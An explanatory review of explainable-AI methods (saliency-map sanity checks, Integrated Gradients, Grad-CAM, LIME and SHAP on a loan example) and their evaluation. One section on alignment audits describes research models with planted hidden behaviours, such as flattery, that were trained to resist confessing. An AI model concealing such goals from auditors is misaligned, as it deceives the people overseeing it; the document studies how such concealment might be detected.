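# Explainable AI for trust, debugging and compliance, and what it offers the search for hidden objectives

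## What explainable AI is for and how explanations are judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Demand for it grew as organisations began to use models that nobody could interpret in health care, lending and criminal justice. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has also made XAI a major focus since 2016, according to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Most of the work aims to help users decide how far to trust a model, help developers find its faults, or help organisations meet legal duties to explain their decisions. Some AI safety researchers now also want to find hidden goals that a model has picked up in training. XAI developed largely without this task in mind, and it is an open question how well its methods and standards of proof suit the search for hidden goals.

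### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. For example, it might take a list of numbers x that describes a person (age, income and perhaps hundreds of other entries) and compute a credit risk score y = f(x). Developers don't write the rule f by hand. They choose the general shape of the network and supply many example inputs with the right answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. Large language models have billions of parameters. Anyone who has the file can look up each one, but this helps very little, because the output depends on how great numbers of them combine, and a single parameter rarely stands for anything a person could name. Older expert systems did not have this problem. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing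 blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them.

One way around the difficulty is to build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules. The other is post-hoc explanation, which means training whatever model works best and computing an explanation for it afterwards. Most post-hoc explanations are local, meaning that they cover a single output. In the usual set-up, as described in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm with access to the model f receives one input x and its decision y, and returns an explanation E(x, y) of that decision. For a refused loan, the explanation might be "the low income of Mr Smith was relevant". Attribution methods give explanations of this kind by scoring how much each input feature contributed to the output. A counterfactual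 explanation would instead state a small change that would have altered the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher.

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across all the inputs it might receive. People often want this more than a local explanation, but it is much harder to get. Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. Brookings reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which local methods were the most common. Staff who wanted a global picture said global methods were much harder to put into practice.

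### Trust, debugging and compliance

One purpose of explainable AI is to help people trust a model when it deserves trust. For example, a dermatologist might use a program that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or harmless. If the program also marks the part of the photograph that determined its classification, the doctor can see whether it used the mole or a shadow beside it, and decide how much to rely on the result. But explanations can also increase trust when it isn't deserved. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people who saw explanations relied more on an AI's decisions whether or not those decisions were right.

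Developers use explanations to debug models. For example, the developer of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might see from the attribution scores that the model treats an actor's name as strong evidence of a positive review. It learned this because the training data contained mostly praise for that actor's films. The name is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The developer may then be able to fix the fault with new data or retraining.

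Compliance requires explanations when, for example, a bank refuses a loan and has to give the applicant reasons. Some lawyers read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as containing a right to such an explanation. Bordt and colleagues call debugging a cooperative context, since everyone involved wants the model to improve, and they place medical decision support there too, at least to a degree. The loan is an adversarial context because the parties' interests diverge. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank has reason to choose one that is hard to challenge.

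In practice, explanations seem to serve developers first. The organisations in the 2020 study mainly used them internally, as "sanity checks" for engineers and to find spurious features, and had difficulty providing them to end users.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes three standards for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Earlier papers had often conflated these two. The third standard, usefulness, is whether people who have the explanation do a stated task better than people without it.

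They illustrate this with an invented system that draws a heatmap over a text, supposedly to show which words mattered. The system colours random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon notice that the odd-looking heatmaps go with bad answers, and they make better decisions about when to accept the model's output. The system is useful, yet every heatmap is false as an account of the model's reasoning. An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mention counterfactual explanations that are perfectly faithful but tell the applicant to change something like age. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will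 reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation for it.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of these standards to measure. People cannot judge it by looking, because if they already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, commonly by erasure, which means deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the model's answer changes. A method can pass one test and fail another, because the tests measure different things. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so a search for counterexamples will always find some. They would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

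Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations are more useful, as researchers often assume. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each 200 points long, and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each curve A or B. The researchers used no real AI. They set the rule themselves, so the correct explanation was known. Somewhere in each curve they added a 30-point peak (A) or valley (B), and they made the rest of the curve jagged enough to hide it. A heatmap showed participants where to look. For a quarter of them it covered the right stretch exactly, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then did 20 test curves without it.

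With an exact heatmap, participants predicted 69% of the labels correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The averages at the lower levels of accuracy were 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. A heatmap that was 70% right therefore helped little, and reducing its accuracy further had no detectable effect. The study could not settle whether the drop in performance between the 100% and 85% levels was real. Even with exact heatmaps, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern that separated A from B. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the heatmap was exact, so those with a faulty one could not tell from their own sense of understanding how well they were doing. The participants were online volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on unlabelled curves. A practised engineer might do better, although the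 rule in the study was far simpler than anything inside a real network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already argued that an evaluation should match what a method claims to offer. They distinguish tests with experts on real tasks, tests with lay people on simplified tasks (the curves are an example), and purely computational tests such as erasure, which are the cheapest to run.

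### What the field's papers and practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues counted what XAI papers claim, using 617 papers dated 2023–2024 from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

| Claim or topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
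| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of what explanation means | 11% |
| Runs a user study | 11% |
| Concept-based: looks for properties people can name, such as "striped", in the network's internal activations | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: tries to work out the network's internal computations | 19% |
| Attribution methods and saliency maps (heatmaps over an image's pixels) | 18% |
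| Data attribution: traces an output back to training examples | 2% |

On these figures, researchers produce methods much faster than they settle what a method should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had. Deep learning also began with methods and got its theory later, they say, but its predictions got measurably better. Their argument seems right for usefulness but is less clear for faithfulness, which more than half the papers say they test, though the tests do not agree with one another.

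The percentages should be read with caution, because the language model recorded what papers claim, not whether the claims hold. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), but with so few checked, the true error rate could be considerably higher. Errors distort small percentages most. If the model wrongly found a user study in 6% of the papers that had none, a true figure of 5% would appear as 11%. The sample of papers is also broader than "post-hoc explanation" suggests. According to the paper's appendix, only about 25% of the papers claim to be mainly about explaining black-box models after training, while about 50% claim to study models that are readable by construction, and the columns extend to ICLR 2025.

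Other counts of user studies differ widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in a large database and confirmed tests with people in only 128, or 0.7%. But they looked for such tests only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases like "user evaluation", so they would have missed studies described only in the body of a paper. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences that put the share at one in five. By any of these counts, only a minority of XAI papers include user studies. Some of those studies are weak. Suh and colleagues found many that in effect asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, which measures plausibility.

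Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about how they used the methods in a recent project. Respondents could give several answers. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, and 3 mentioned compliance. Twenty-four chose attribution, using 16 different techniques between them, although attribution accounts for less than a fifth of the recent papers. Eighteen respondents chose a method for its ease of use or good documentation, 16 for its popularity and 10 for its rigorous testing.

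To check whether an explanation was correct, 15 respondents compared it with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks, 12 used a quantitative metric and 4 ran a user study. Eight did not check at all, and 5 of those assumed that the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. Fifteen said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 of the 34 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. The exact proportions deserve little weight because the survey is small, about 70% of the respondents were academics, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to answer. Comparison with expert knowledge is a sensible check when the expert knows what a sound model should do and wants to confirm it. It is a poor check when the model may be doing something that no expert expects, because an explanation that correctly showed this behaviour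 would look like a mistake.

### Hidden objectives and four questions for a method

A hidden objective is a goal that a model has acquired in training and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. For example, an assistant might answer nearly every question well but tilt its advice whenever one country's interests are at stake. The film-review model's reliance on an actor's name is a crude shortcut that should produce visible errors as soon as the reviews change, whereas this assistant may pass every ordinary test. An alignment audit is an investigation that looks for hidden objectives or other unwanted tendencies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to compare auditing tools, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, are habits more than goals, but the investigator's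 problem is similar.

Four questions help to judge whether an XAI method would be any use to such an investigator.

1. Does the method work when nobody knows what to look for? The developer in the film-review example recognised the actor's name as a fault on sight. An auditor has no such list of suspects, and the investigators in AuditBench receive no description of the planted behaviour.

2. Can its user learn anything about inputs not yet seen? A local explanation covers one output. If an objective affects the model only in rare situations, a thousand faithful explanations of everyday outputs may contain no trace of it.

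3. Does it hold up if the model or its owner gains from concealment? The bank that picks a convenient explanation is the owner's version of the problem. In the other version the model itself has learned to conceal, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models further to resist confessing. A method that works for a cooperative engineer may fail in either case.

4. Did anyone test it against a known truth? With an ordinary network nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, so a convincing result may be an error that happens to look good. Researchers can get round this by building the truth in, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves and Sheshadri and colleagues with their models. The price is some realism, since a behaviour that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues used two different ways of planting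 each behaviour so that their results would depend less on either.

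## Saliency maps tested on networks with randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a partial test of an image classifier's heatmaps that doesn't require knowing the correct ones. A trained network's heatmap should at least differ from that of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmap for both.

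### How gradients become a heatmap

An image classifier receives pixel values and computes a score for each class, such as "dog" or "fireboat". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest possible classifier, whose score for an image I is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

In this linear model, the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any one image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, ∂S/∂I. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which training uses to work out how to adjust the parameters, can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels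 at each pixel and drew the result as a saliency map.

The gradient only describes small changes, which is a problem when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give x a score of 0, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

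Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, usually a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the path runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), which illustrates a property called completeness. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

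Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing gives half to each. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". They relied on mathematical requirements such as completeness because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the claim that only Integrated Gradients satisfies these requirements, and prove uniqueness under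 revised sets.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, works with the network's internal activations instead of its pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid that records where the filter responded. In the last convolutional layer the filters may respond to things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions, and then adds the maps together:

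αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse, only 14 × 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly describe, so it can show that the network used the cat but not whether it used the cat's stripes. For finer detail, they multiplied it by the map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation produces sharp, attractive maps, but they had already noticed that for a photograph of a dog and a cat, its maps for the two classes were nearly identical.

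One test of Grad-CAM compared a box drawn around its highlighted region with a box around the real object. Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, against 61.1% for the plain gradient. This is a reasonable test if the network recognises objects from the objects themselves. But as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a network might recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and a faithful map would then score worse for showing the leaf.

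### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that outlines sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector has no access to the network, so its output cannot explain the network's behaviour. Yet someone who sees a neat outline of a bird may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

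"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. One starts by computing a map for a trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and computes the map again. This is repeated down through the layers until nothing the network learned is left. A variant randomises each layer separately and keeps the rest intact. The network for photographs was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and randomised in 17 stages. Smaller networks were used for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for small pictures of clothing.

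In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. For the photographs, they also used SSIM (structural similarity), which compares matching patches of two images, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

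| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes substantially | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

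Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. Its signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, yet a viewer could still make out the bird in the map.

The most worrying example involved a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network whose weights were all random. A doctor could not have told from the map whether the model had learned anything, let alone anything sensible.

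### Why a random network produces outlines

To see where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. Each ReLU is on when the filter's output at that position is positive. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's nine weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a patch of even colour they are all in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge some of them switch, which changes the gradient. The edges therefore appear even when the weights are random. The researchers suggest, but don't prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

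Integrated Gradients and gradient × input produce maps that resemble the image because both multiply gradients by the input. If a random network gives random gradients, the product is a noisy copy of the image. Guided Backpropagation's problem comes from its altered backward pass. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that many methods that alter the backpropagation rules are unfaithful for this reason, and that methods using the ordinary gradient avoid this particular problem.

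### Objections to the test

Part of the dispute is about how to measure similarity. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the study, defended Integrated Gradients against the finding that its maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, these pixels have an attribution of exactly 0 in every network, and so many shared zeros push the rank correlation of the absolute values close to 1, whatever the other pixels' attributions are. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. It could hardly go lower, because multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.424. When they kept the signs, it dropped to 0.

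This is a good defence of the numbers that Integrated Gradients produces, and the full 2018 paper also reports the signed correlations. It is a weaker defence of the heatmaps people look at, because many show only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people use the pictures and not the numbers, and that carelessly made pictures lose information.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in the randomisation tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to it because it determines the answer. The saliency maps for the two networks can then look alike even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because many show one object in the centre.

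They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from a chosen group, here the espresso. The maps for a random network marked both halves of the image. After training, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both marked only the espresso. They got similar results with digits next to rectangles and circles, where they trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape.

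Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the network to some extent, so the claim that it is independent of the model is too strong. But the evidence is mainly example maps on simple artificial tasks, and it does not show that the method is useful for bone X-rays. If the maps for a trained and a random network look the same on the images a doctor actually uses, the doctor cannot use them to find out anything about what the network has learned, even if the task partly explains the similarity.

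Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the practice of ranking methods by how much their maps change. They proved that a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score under SSIM, because noise has no consistent relation to anything. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration supports this, since all their measures gave values close to 0 when they compared a gradient map with random noise. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so noise may explain some of the plain gradient's good score.

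Binder and colleagues also showed that a partly randomised network keeps some of what it had learned. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake relevant, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. The researchers also randomised one layer in a network with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. The network's scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

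They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. On the occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The two tests gave nearly opposite results for Guided Backpropagation. This may be because the score for an ordinary photograph usually depends on the object that the map outlines, so even a map that reflected little about the network would pick good regions to blur. The occlusion test has a weakness too, because a network may respond oddly to partly blurred images, which are unlike its training data.

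Binder and colleagues do not reject the idea that changing a model should change its explanation, but they recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. Their argument about surviving layers is also weak when all the weights are random, as they were for the bone X-rays.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two ways to repair the measurement. The first averages maps over several noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second drops similarity measures and checks whether the map becomes more complex when all the weights are random. The results may also not carry over to other kinds of data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

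### How researchers validate image maps in 2025 and 2026

Papers on image attribution now commonly include the randomisation test, usually alongside other tests. Some of these check whether the map marks the labelled object. Others use insertion curves, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. The researcher starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the class score should rise quickly. The same paper calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

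*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for its original purpose. The maps from its new method can look like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomised all the network's parameters and recomputed the maps for 100 ImageNet images. The average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4%. This is good evidence that the method does more than trace edges.

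Other papers rely on the test more than its critics would advise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and calls it a complementary diagnostic, but still treats the version of its method with the lowest similarity as the most sensitive to the network's parameters. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses 32 test images, randomises ten randomly chosen layers, and interprets a larger change as greater dependence on what the network learned. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, uses a drop in the average size of the saliency scores after randomisation as its evidence. This is a weak form of the test, because scores can shrink everywhere without changing which tissues rank highest.

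The result can also depend on which layer the researcher randomises. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising one layer by itself left a rank correlation of 0.92 between the old and new maps, while randomising another left 0.10. A researcher who tested only the first layer could have reported a clear failure, and one who tested only the second could have reported a clear pass.

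### What a pass or a failure means for finding faults

A failure is strong evidence against a method if the researcher randomised all the weights, kept the signs in the map and used images where the right answer isn't the only object present. If the map still doesn't change, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned in training. A failure on ordinary images is still a good reason not to use the method for debugging on images of that kind, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless everywhere. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods with altered backpropagation have helped to detect spurious correlations, although several of them barely react to random weights.

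A pass means much less, because the test compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing, which is about the largest difference there could be. Someone looking for a hidden fault has to tell two trained networks apart, such as a skin classifier that relies on the mole and one that relies on a shadow beside it. Both are very different from a random network, so a method could pass the test on each and still highlight the mole in both. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso images come closer to what an investigator needs, because the researchers had built in the right answer and could check whether the map showed it. But they also knew which half of the picture to look at. To learn whether a map would reveal the shadow to someone who didn't suspect it, researchers have to plant such a fault and show the maps to people who don't know about it.

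## LIME and SHAP explaining a loan model

Banks usually keep their data in tables, with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature. LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used attribution methods for such data, produce a list of features with a number beside each, rather than a heatmap over an image. Both can explain any model, because the user only has to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs.

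For example, suppose a bank's model scores applicants on two features, income and debt:

| | Has debt | No debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 50 |
| Low income | 10 | 50 |

A third of applicants have a high income, half have debt, and the two are unrelated. Perhaps high earners with debt tend to have repaid it reliably, while low earners with debt are overstretched. Anna has a high income and debt, so her score is 70. Someone who knew nothing about her would expect the average score of 40. Someone who knew only her income would expect 60, the average of 70 and 50. Someone who knew only about her debt would expect 30, because two thirds of the people with debt have low incomes and score 10.

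### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single input. LIME has four steps:

1. Describe the input x by components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text, patches of an image or the entries on a loan form.
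2. Make many copies of the input with random components removed, and run the model f on each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The setting σ controls how quickly the weights fall.
4. Fit a simple surrogate model g, normally a weighted sum of a few components, by minimising the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

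The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. In Anna's case there are only four possible copies, and we can use the four expected scores above as the model's outputs for them. Suppose the full application has weight 1, each copy with one feature removed has weight 1/2, and the copy with neither feature has weight 1/4. The best surrogate is then

g = 31.1 + 33.3 × (income present) + 3.3 × (debt present)

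This gives Anna about 68 points instead of 70, because no sum of two separate terms can match all four scores. Debt's coefficient also depends on the weights. It is 0 if all four copies count equally, and it approaches 10 as the weights fall more steeply.

With more features, LIME uses a random sample of the possible copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", for instance, removing patches of the image cannot reveal why. A linear surrogate may fit badly even close to the input, although the user can measure how badly.

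### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the 30 points by which Anna's score exceeds the average.

Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of a full set F, is

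φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Anna has two features, so there are two orders:

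| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = +20 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Debt first | 70 − 30 = +40 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with three properties. Local accuracy is the same requirement as completeness in Integrated Gradients, so Anna's values must add up to 70 − 40 = 30. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets 0. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are known, its value must not be lower in the second. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

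An exact calculation requires v(S) for every subset of features, which is over a million subsets for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations Lundberg and Lee developed, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with weights that produce Shapley values. The copies with all features and with none get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two copies. Anna's surrogate is 40 + 30 × (income present) + 0 × (debt present).

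### Why debt gets a value of zero

The model uses debt, because Anna's score would drop from 70 to 50 if she paid hers off. Debt still gets a value of 0, since its effect depends on income. When Anna's income is unknown, her debt lowers the expected score by 10, as most people with debt have low incomes. Once her income is known, the debt raises the score by 10, so the two effects average to 0.

Statisticians call this an interaction. Income alone adds 20 points and debt alone subtracts 10, which would put Anna at 50 if the effects simply added up. The other 20 points come from the combination, and the Shapley rule gives half of them to each feature. Debt's 10 points cancel the 10 it subtracts alone, so its Shapley value is zero.

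None of the three properties guarantees that the model ignores a feature assigned a value of 0. Checking more applicants can reveal that this model uses debt, but only if the sample includes someone for whom the contributions don't cancel. For a low earner with debt, for example, both features get −15.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with an entry missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value for each missing feature. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known features. The result therefore depends on the comparison group. If the bank compared Anna only with other high earners, the starting score would be 60, income would get 0 and debt would get +10. Debt would then be the important feature, even though neither the model nor Anna had changed.

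Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee also allow a shortcut that treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones from other people's records. When features are related, this can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Under the full definition, a feature may receive credit even if the model never uses it. For example, if postcode is correlated with income, knowing an applicant's postcode changes the expected score. Someone checking a lender's model for a forbidden feature would need to know which version the software used.

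A large value also doesn't mean the feature predicts repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME and SHAP both give importance to suppressor variables. These have no statistical association with the outcome, but a model can use them to correct for noise in another feature.

### The impossibility theorem

Anna's zero comes from an example built to produce it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete here if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of other models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, as Anna's missing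 two points illustrate.

In the theorem, a user applies any rule they like to the attributions to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near an input, such as "a slightly higher income would raise Anna's score" and "it would not". The family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Under these conditions, no rule can beat random guessing in the worst case. The chance of accepting the first claim when it is true and the chance of rejecting it when it is false add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

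An attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't show how a small change in a feature would affect the score. Suppose the score depends only on income, the average score is 40 and Anna's is 60. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so income's attribution is +20 whether the score is rising, flat or falling around Anna's income. If her score were 40, the attribution would be 0 even if a small raise would change the score sharply. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because a model can be a sum of single-feature curves.

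As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. The bank can check whether a higher income would help Anna by running the model on many copies of her application with slightly different incomes. It can check whether debt matters by removing the debt, which makes the score fall to 50. They argue that such repeated queries can outperform more complex attribution methods once the task is clear.

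This is good advice for someone with a definite suspicion. It helps less when nobody knows which feature to vary, or when the important behaviour appears only with an unusual combination of features. People often use attributions to decide what to test, but a low attribution value does not justify ruling out a feature.

### Where attributions still help

The theorem says that a method can fail on some models in a rich family. It doesn't say how often this happens with models trained on real data, and it doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, with features treated as independent, the SHAP value is

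φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and E[xᵢ] its average. If Anna earns 10,000 euros more than average and income's value is +20, each extra 1,000 euros is worth 2 points, whatever her income.

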